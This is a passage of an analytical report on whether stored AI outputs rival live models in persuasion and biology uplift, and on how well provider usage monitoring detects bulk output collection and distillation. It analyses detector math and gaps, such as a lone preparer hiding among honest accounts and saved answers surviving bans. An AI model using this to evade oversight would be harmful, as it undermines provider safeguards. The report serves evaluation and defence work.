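where N is the number of people who see the message or the invitation to talk, r is the share who read the message or have the conversation, and e is the average change in opinion among those who do. Suppose that a campaign invites 100,000 people to talk to GPT-4o about a policy and 1% accept. With an effect of 10.1 points, the total is 100,000 × 0.01 × 10.1 = 10,100 points. If the campaign shows GPT-4o's message to another 100,000 people and 5% read it, the total is 100,000 × 0.05 × 7.2 = 36,000 points, about three and a half times as much. The two shares are invented, but the effects are those that the 2025 experiments imply. The message comes out ahead whenever more than 1.41% of people read it.

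This calculation treats a ten-point change in one person as equal to a one-point change in each of ten people. That may be reasonable for average opinion but not for votes, since a small change in opinion will change someone's vote only if they were already close to switching.

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that reach usually decides the outcome because it varies far more than persuasiveness. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The same reasoning applies to stored messages that few people see. If 1% of viewers read a message properly, it needs about 141,000 views to match 1,000 conversations. The most-viewed Fish Food tweet passed that number, but the least-viewed fell far short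 of it.

The effects in these experiments also depend on participants' attention, which the researchers paid for. Outside the experiments, people online can scroll past a message or ignore an invitation to chat. According to Noels and colleagues, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots persuade each person about as well as human-made video advertisements, but that the cost of getting voters to talk to chatbots limits their use. Even among the paid participants in Costello and colleagues' newer experiment, 5.1% of those assigned to the discussion left before the final question, compared with 0.8% of those assigned to the single message.

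A live model can be much less persuasive in ordinary use than in an assigned conversation. For the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single assigned conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

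This was partly because 40% of the people with the persuasive chatbot never encountered its argument, even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about the economy. But low exposure isn't the full explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who encountered the argument because of the experiment. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else persuades people much less than a discussion of the subject. People whose conversations offered more openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often, but they were no more persuaded. This gives little reason to expect that repeating a message to the same people would work as well as showing it to new ones.

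Velez and colleagues tested a live chatbot, so their results don't show how much less persuasive a stored message would be outside an experiment than in one. To find out, researchers could post stored messages where people normally read them, record how many people see each one, and survey those people and a comparable group who saw something else.

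## Biology uplift studies and how they could test prepared material

In the persuasion experiments, researchers compared a live model with text it had written earlier. None of the main biology trials makes this comparison, but their records show where novices went wrong, and some of their mistakes were about questions that someone could have answered in advance.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five tasks that model virus production, using a low-risk virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without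 their usual safety filters. Participants got goals but no instructions, and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
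|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't distinguish no effect from a doubling.

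Models do seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

The internet group could read forums but not post questions, so they could only find material that already existed. In effect, the trial compared material made in advance with the same material plus a live model. However, nobody had selected or checked that material for the five tasks, as a preparer would. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Videos can't answer questions, but they can show hand movements that are hard to describe, an advantage that a store of model-written text would not have.

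The people with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a photograph. Those who used models more did no better at growing cells, the only core task with enough successes for the comparison. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that trials like this may underestimate what a model can do in the real world. Participants may be slow to learn how to use it, and other people may need months to build tools that make it more useful, such as a store of checked answers.

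### Wrong choices before the hands-on step

At first, the trial seemed to show that manual skill was the main obstacle to assembling DNA. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and decide how to join them before doing anything by hand. In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task.

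In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with models. The paper reports that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong way to join them. Only 29 people could have succeeded at the hands-on step. Twelve did, which is 41% of those 29 and 21% of the original 56.

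A store could have helped the other 31 people who requested materials. They all had the same 17 pieces and the same goal, so a single correct entry would have answered the question for everyone. If all 31 had received that entry and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12, or 32% of the model group instead of 16%.

This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the hands-on work. A real preparer also might not know which materials the end user can get. Of the 29 people who made the right choices, 17 still didn't finish, so wrong choices were not the only obstacle.

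Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions much worse. A store prepared with a newer model should therefore contain fewer errors. But a novice also needs less skill to get a good answer from a newer model, so having an expert ask the questions may be less of an advantage.

### Novices who scored lower than the models they used

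Models made a clearer difference to tasks that people could do entirely on a computer. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and over 17% for those with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

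The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, models scored 0.492 without human help, while novices who used models scored 0.253. On a set of questions about biology research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Refusals probably explain little of this gap, because 89.6% of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Many of these novices tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

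This gap matters for compiled use because a skilled preparer could close much of it by asking the questions properly. Suppose a store contains the models' own answers to some of the molecular biology questions, and the end user gets every other question wrong. The store would match the novices with live models if it covered 51% of the questions (0.253 / 0.492 = 0.51). For the questions about biology research, it would have to cover 70%. The store could cover fewer questions if the preparer corrected some of the models' mistakes, but it would have to cover more if the questions that are easy to foresee are also the ones that novices already get right with a live model.

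Talking to a model also helped in some cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. A few participants found some of the exam's questions online, which weakens this evidence. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models and the average model alone scored almost the same, 0.413 and 0.411.

One of the eight task sets happens to resemble a test of prepared material. For a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper it was based on. Participants with only the internet scored 0.582 and those with models scored 0.534, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, with the paper in hand, participants mainly had to read rather than search for information. If so, one well-chosen document was enough to remove the advantage of a live model. But the instructions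 for the human participants left out a required section, and the models sometimes refused to help, so other explanations are possible. The document was also written by scientists rather than a model.

Nobody has directly tested how much more a skilled person can get from a model than a novice can, and then pass on to the novice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much models helped people grow cells, but their participants were all close to novices.

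### Judging a finished plan

Some evaluators ask people to write a plan for laboratory work instead of doing the work. These trials come closer to testing prepared material, because the score depends on a finished document that someone else could use later.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with AI models as for those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, the difference in success rates depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, the model group's rate would have been 34%, and if 50% had, it would have been 82%.

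UK AISI scores plans written by models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that the plan lacks something essential. It checked the scale by testing some of the plans in a laboratory. This check is valuable because a plan can look convincing and still be useless. The result is good evidence that novices can use a model to produce a document worth saving. It doesn't show that another novice could follow the document, and UK AISI notes that such instructions are generally hard for non-experts to write or follow.

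A larger study of written plans distinguishes a model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 red teams of non-experts, who wrote hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group of teams planned with only the internet on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Two other groups had one day each, one with only the internet and the other with the model from the start. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

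Gupta and colleagues call the model's effect on new plans generative uplift and its effect on existing plans revisionist uplift. In at least one of the four areas, the two changed in opposite directions, so a study that measured only one would have been misleading. They found no material uplift in biology, where 139 teams took part, and found it only for radiological plans. The developers then added safeguards for the radiological area, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

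Uplift counted as material only if the same measure improved substantially, and by more than chance would explain, for both new and revised plans. This protects against false alarms, but it could miss a model that is dangerous mainly because of its stored outputs. A model that helped people write much better plans from scratch but could not improve a plan they already had would not meet the criterion, even though an end user who received one of the new plans would still benefit from the model's help.

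Some of the improvement in the revised plans could come from extra time, because the teams that revised them had both a model and a second day to think, and no group got a second day without the model. To learn about stored material, researchers would need to give people a plan somebody else had prepared, with and without a live model to help them adapt it.

The AI developer Reflection ran a much smaller planning trial before it released its Beam model. Reflection acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the trial did not test laboratory skill, troubleshooting or whether the plans would work, but concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3, the comparison model, offers material help to novices in biology. The trial only weakly supports that conclusion because it was small, had no statistically significant result and included one large outlier. It provides even weaker support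 for a claim about plans that an expert had corrected.

### Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting

Tacit knowledge is the usual reason to doubt that written plans are enough. It is know-how that people find difficult to document or teach, such as the feel of a tool or an expert's sense that something is going wrong. If laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, stored text would help a novice very little, but a live model that communicates in text might not help much more.

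Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty, and that people who rely on inexperience as a protection underestimate how quickly novices can learn the easier ones. They do not discuss stored outputs, but their estimates of learning times suggest where such outputs might help.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn | Likely help from stored text |
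|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Some, but the person still has to practise |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | A complete written procedure |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Good, if the person finds the right entry |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Only for conditions the preparer knows about |
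| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | General advice at most |

A live model's advantage is clearest in the last two rows, because those questions depend on what the person has in front of them. Neither a live model nor a store of prepared material can replace practice in manual techniques.

The evidence is mixed on how much these skills limit novices. Jia and colleagues note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students enter a yearly competition to engineer organisms. But most of those students had teachers, so their success is weaker evidence about a person working alone from text. The result for growing cells is more relevant. Experts had expected this task to be difficult without a mentor, yet 55% of the novices with only the internet succeeded.

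However, most people in Active Site's trial failed at the harder tasks even with models. Professional researchers seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports on a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory.

It is also unclear whether a novice who runs into trouble needs a live model. UK AISI reports that novices who interacted more with a model during laboratory work were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such relationship. Neither finding is conclusive, because people who ask more questions may be more determined or in more trouble. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes everyday laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations,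 and a preparer can't write an entry for a photograph that the end user hasn't taken yet.

However, many laboratory problems are common enough to predict. UK AISI tests models on questions about such problems, and the best models score almost 90% higher than human experts. Somebody had to write those questions in advance, and a preparer could do the same and save the answers. But high scores on a question set do not show that a novice could find the right answer and use it.

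Live models can also be poor at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents records from 20 points where a real laboratory had to choose its next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it. An expert might be able to supply such hints in advance, which would make a store of prepared material useful even to someone who also had a live model.

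A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows the kinds of flaws a preparer could remove by checking a model's answers in advance. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten volunteers a three-day biology task. Three of the five with a model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without, though with so few people the difference could easily be chance. In preliminary tests, answers from another version of the model had often included an instruction to press a red button on equipment that had none. A preparer who knew the equipment would delete that instruction. Volunteers also complained that the final version's long answers slowed their work, and a preparer could shorten them.

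### A trial with four groups

None of these studies includes people who cannot use a model themselves but have answers that an expert prepared with one. A trial with four groups could compare such people with the participants in existing trials.

| Group | Internet | Live model | Expert-prepared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Yes | No | No |
| Live model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Store | Yes | No | Yes |
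| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers already measure uplift by comparing the live-model group with the internet group. Comparing the store group with the internet group would measure the uplift from compiled use. Comparing the store group with the live-model group would test the sceptic's premise that a live user does at least as well as someone using a store. The fourth group would show whether a live model still helps people who already have a good store, and vice versa.

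The task should be harmless. For example, novices could spend a day repairing a bicycle with several faults. One fault could be a buckled wheel, since straightening it takes practice as well as instructions. Another could be a rare fault that the preparer is unlikely to foresee. A mechanic who does not know which group each participant is in would measure the results, such as how far the wheel wobbles sideways when it spins.

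Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks with separate stages, so that people who fail one stage can still attempt the next. Separate stages would be especially useful for testing prepared material, because they would show whether it fails to help with manual work, with rare faults or throughout. They also recommend tasks that very few people can complete without a model, since nobody can measure an improvement if almost everyone already succeeds.

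The researchers could measure coverage at the same time by recording every question the live-model group asks and having somebody check whether the store answers it. The preparer must finish the store before seeing any of these questions. If the store covers 80% of them but its users still do badly, they probably had trouble finding or applying the answers. If it covers 30%, the preparer did not foresee what people would need.

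### How many people the trial would need

Suppose that 5% of the internet group would complete the whole task, and the researchers want to be able to detect an increase to 15%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance (the power of the trial) of detecting a real one. A standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

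where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.05 and 0.15, the two terms in the brackets are 0.832 and 0.352. Their sum squared is 1.40, and dividing by 0.10² gives 140 people per group, or 560 in all.

This number is enough for a single comparison. Researchers who make several comparisons are more likely to find a difference by luck, so they need a stricter standard for each. If they plan four comparisons and divide the 5% risk equally among them, they need about 200 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a risk of only 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which would require about 240 people per group.

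| Success rates to distinguish | Accepted risk of a false finding | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 5% | 140 | 560 |
| 5% and 15% | 1.25% (four comparisons) | 200 | 800 |
| 5% and 15% | 0.5% | 240 | 960 |
| 15% and 20% | 5% | 900 | 3,600 |
| 5% and 7% | 5% | 2,200 | 8,800 |
| 50% and 70% | 5% | 93 | 372 |

The comparison between the store and the live model may be the hardest to make. If 15% of people succeed with a live model and 20% succeed with a store, the trial would need about 900 people per group to detect the difference reliably. A trial with 140 per group would probably find no significant difference, but that would not mean the two are equally useful.

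The last two rows of the table both describe a 1.4-fold gain, about the size that Hong and colleagues estimated. Detecting it takes about 2,200 people per group when success is rare, but only 93 when half of the internet group succeeds. Researchers could design a task with some stages that many novices complete and others that few do. They could then measure modest gains on the easier stages and still learn whether anyone completes the whole task.

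Active Site's trial shows the risk of assuming success rates in advance. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. In the companion forecasting study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and people with strong forecasting records expected 12% and 27%. Because the real rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pilot with the internet group alone would be a cheap way to avoid this mistake.

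Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift trials should aim for statistical significance at all. They think people and laboratories vary too much, and researchers learn more by recording in detail how a few people succeed or fail. Researchers can use such records to explain a result, as SecureBio and RAND did in their analysis of Active Site's trial. But the records cannot show whether prepared material helps more than a live model on average, so a trial of prepared material would need both detailed records and enough people to measure that difference.

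### A fair amount of preparation

The result will depend heavily on how long the expert spends preparing the store. An hour may produce a poor one, while a team working for a year could write a better manual than any real preparer would. The researchers could test two preparation times, such as one day and two weeks, and report the computing used in each. They would have to tell the preparer the kind of task and the equipment available, which a real preparer would probably know, but withhold the particular faults.

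A store from a single expert would also make the trial a test of that expert. Suppose instead that ten experts each prepare a store, and 14 people use each one. People who share a store will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 14 independent people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people who share a store and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With m = 14 and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.65, and the store group needs about 231 people instead of 140.

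The four groups alone can't show how much of a store's value comes from the model, since the expert might have written an equally good manual without it. The researchers could ask a second set of experts to prepare stores in the same number of hours using only the internet, and give those stores to a fifth group. If that is too expensive, mechanics who don't know how each store was made could compare the two kinds of store for accuracy and completeness, but this wouldn't test whether novices can use them equally well.

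The live-model group needs adequate training too. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training in using models, but suspected that this was not enough. If people in the live-model group barely know how to question a model, an excellent store will look better than it should. The new guidelines also recommend fixing the model version during a trial. Active Site's participants received two new models partway through. A finished store stays the same for everyone, but it is easy to copy, so the researchers would have to make sure that nobody passed it to the groups without one.

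Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 560 people would cost about $7 million. But according to METR, most of the costs are fixed, and a one-day bicycle repair would need far less time and equipment than eight weeks in a laboratory. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

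Laboratory trials also take much longer than the days or weeks that companies usually leave between training a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running them separately from releases, perhaps twice a year. It considers this tolerable if the developer can strengthen a model's safeguards when a later trial finds a problem. This reasoning is weaker for compiled use, because stronger safeguards don't affect answers that people have already saved.

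### The hazard of making the store

A trial of this kind on a dangerous task would require creating the material that evaluators worry about. Once an expert had collected and corrected a model's answers for novices, anyone who obtained the file could use it. A trial of live use also leaves conversations and notes that need protection, but these are full of false starts and mistakes and haven't been organised into a guide.

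Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria and rule out tasks in which a likely mistake could produce something hazardous. Researchers testing prepared material should apply the same rule to the documents. A set of documents about bicycle repair would do no harm if a participant took it home or published it, so the researchers could share it with others who wanted to check the result.

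With this precaution, evaluators would have to apply the results to tasks they had not tested. Even if a store gave bicycle novices 80% of the benefit of a live model, a store about biology might not do the same. The proportion might be lower for work with many unforeseen failures and higher for work that depends on one difficult choice, such as selecting the right pieces of DNA. Researchers could estimate how much it varies by running the trial on several harmless tasks that differ in these respects. They could also compare published uplift trials stage by stage, looking for mistakes that a correct answer in advance would have prevented, without writing down any of the dangerous answers.

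## What usage monitoring can see when outputs are collected in bulk

To build a real store of dangerous answers, someone would first have to get them from a model. If the model runs on a company's computers, the company can see every question and answer, and usually knows the account, time, network address and payment method. After the preparer has saved the answers, the company can't tell whether anyone has opened the file, passed it on or acted on it. Usage monitoring can therefore prevent harm only if the company acts before the preparer has what they need.

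### One request or many accounts

A provider can examine a single exchange (one prompt and the model's reply), all of one account's activity, or the combined activity of accounts that seem linked. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, check exchanges one at a time and can block an answer before anyone saves it. They work best when a request is dangerous in itself.

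Many requests in a bulk collection look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning. Any business customer might send that once, but Anthropic received variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, which is unusual for businesses.

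Harmful purposes can also be invisible in a single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a network of dating apps that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, but the apps defrauded customers by telling them they were talking to humans. In another case, someone in Russia used Claude to buy goods with military uses while hiding the goods' destination. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and suppliers, and Anthropic calls them "individually mundane".

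Checking a whole account reveals more, such as how many requests it sends and how repetitive they are, but a collector can still resemble a busy honest user. Lee (2026) simulated an imaginary AI company's traffic in *Inference-Layer Security*. A typical account collecting outputs for distillation sent about 33 requests in each of four daily sessions, while an honest heavy user sent about 25 in each of five. Lee assumed these numbers, and knows of no public dataset of real usage that labels malicious accounts. Lee notes that publishing one would embarrass the provider and help attackers.

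Linked accounts can reveal a pattern that no single account shows. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI found 16,000 similar prompts from 4,000 users in two days. Each user sent an average of four, far too few to stand out by volume.

### Campaigns to train rival models

The best-documented cases of bulk collection are distillation campaigns, in which AI companies gather a competitor's outputs to train their own models. Nobody has shown that these companies collected the outputs for people to use directly, so the campaigns are only indirect evidence about collections that people could use to cause harm.

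In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic counted the exchanges in its own records and attributed them using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

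The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic honest user could also reach. Anthropic's September report describes larger campaigns. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period given.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
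| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts could be too low because they leave out accounts that Anthropic failed to connect to a company, or too high because services that resell access to Claude mix the traffic of several customers. Some of Alibaba's accounts, for instance, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Not every exchange began as a request for training data. Moonshot passed some of its customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from Moonshot's model, and saved at least some of the exchanges.

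A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation the same month. It names six Chinese companies and puts the total since late 2024 at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The agencies can draw on more than one company's records, which gives the accusation more weight, but at least one detail looks wrong. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models whose outputs DeepSeek collected between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

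OpenAI published its account of the July case, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. According to OpenAI, the operators wanted protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. They did not gain direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but is unsure whether all of it is connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons".

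Distillation is a standard training method that American companies use on their own models, and Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over where illicit extraction ends and normal industry practice begins. This dispute matters less for judging what monitoring can detect, because the provider has the same records of a collection whether or not it breaks the rules.

### A 90 to 99% reduction in what?

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new defences had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic measured the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This measure does not cover ordinary answers, which are what most end users of a store would need.

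The defences also concentrate on reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained models on Claude's outputs. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes the outputs less useful for training. It affects the usefulness of a saved repair guide much less, because a householder can follow the guide without knowing how the model arrived at it.

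The percentage also covers only the distillers Anthropic can identify. If some collectors went unnoticed both before and after the change, the reduction across all collectors could be much smaller. But other parts of the defence would also affect someone preparing outputs in advance. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, and it restricts accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning.

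### Comparing a window of traffic with normal use

Companies say little about how their detectors work, but academic researchers have published some. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, judge queries in groups of 1,500, which they call windows. A window can come from one account or from many. The program turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar queries get similar numbers. It then compares the window with a sample of normal traffic by calculating

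D = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the normal sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

D is close to zero when a window of queries contains the same mixture as a sample of normal traffic. If the window contains many queries on an unusual subject or with an unusual structure, queries inside it resemble one another more than they resemble normal traffic, and D rises. To set the limit above which D is suspicious, the program calculates D for 1,000 pairs of normal samples and takes the value that 95% of them fall below. This method needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because providers seldom have reliable ones.

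The researchers tested it on fourteen combinations of attack queries and normal queries, taken from four published methods of copying a model. The attack queries included medical questions and text derived from Wikipedia, and the normal queries included film reviews, news items and real conversations with chatbots.

| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
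| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

These are good results, and the detector had fewer false alarms than any of the six older methods in the comparison. But the test was easier than a real provider's task. In most combinations, the normal queries all came from one kind of work, whereas a provider's customers ask about many subjects. The detector also responds to any unusual concentration of queries, so a hospital that sends thousands of medical questions on its first day as a customer might set it off.

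Lee's simulation also illustrates that a provider may not know how good its detector is. Lee scored one detector on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding malicious sessions without flagging honest ones. The detector scored 0.993 when judged against perfect knowledge of who was malicious, but 0.313 when judged against the delayed and partly mistaken records that a company's staff would have. Most of that drop came from errors in the records rather than errors by the detector.

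### A hundred collectors among a million accounts

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are rare. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them are collecting outputs for a harmful store. Its detector catches 95% of the collectors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then flags 95 collectors and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 honest accounts. The share of alarms that are right is

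95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

or fewer than one in a hundred. The next table shows how this changes if the detector makes fewer mistakes about honest accounts.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | 95 | 3,000 | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

A provider can improve on this with more evidence. A second test of every flagged account, with the same error rates as the first, would leave about 90 collectors and 100 honest accounts if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Staff could examine that many by hand. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because an honest customer who sends large batches of similar requests may fail both tests for the same reason.

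The calculation also helps explain why distillation is easier to police than a small store of outputs. If 10,000 of the million accounts belonged to collectors, about 49% of the accounts flagged by the original detector would be collectors' accounts, instead of 0.9%. Distillation campaigns use thousands of accounts, and investigators who identify a few can look for others with the same payment details or timing. If a single preparer used a single account, the detector would probably flag it along with about 10,000 honest accounts, and investigators would have no related accounts to help them pick it out.

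### What the collector keeps after a ban

Since saved answers survive a ban, the number that a collector keeps is roughly

K = r × d

where r is the number of useful exchanges per day and d is the number of days before the provider acts. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. If a provider had banned all of them after two hours, Alibaba would have kept about 250,000 exchanges, or roughly 70 per account. After a week it would have kept about 21 million.

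The delays companies have reported vary widely. OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July and says it fully disrupted the campaign on 28 July, nearly four weeks later. Lee assumed that a company eventually identifies only 10% of the sessions in which someone collects outputs for distillation, and that half of those identifications take more than about 90 days. These figures are guesses based on experience in the field, and real providers may do better or worse.

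Monitoring can keep a preparer from completing a useful store only if the provider acts before the preparer has collected enough outputs. The boiler guide in which advice depends on the last three outcomes has 1,030 entries. Generating five answers for each would take 5,150 exchanges, or about six days at 850 a day, and a ban after that wouldn't affect the guide. An earlier ban would leave gaps, but they may not be in the most useful places. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions that follow Zipf's law, someone who starts with the most common questions and loses access after 100 of them already has 53% coverage.

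Anthropic describes a case in which a ban probably came too late in this sense. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and Anthropic banned the group's accounts. By then the group had built a set of simulation programs that run offline without Claude. Anthropic does not say whether Claude helped to write them. The group's one known test of a guided rocket apparently failed, and within hours the group went back to Claude to find out why, so it still found live access useful.

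Banned users may also return. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in a reseller's network, another takes its place. This lets a collector continue, but each new account gives the provider another chance to detect the collection.

### Whether a small harmful store would show up

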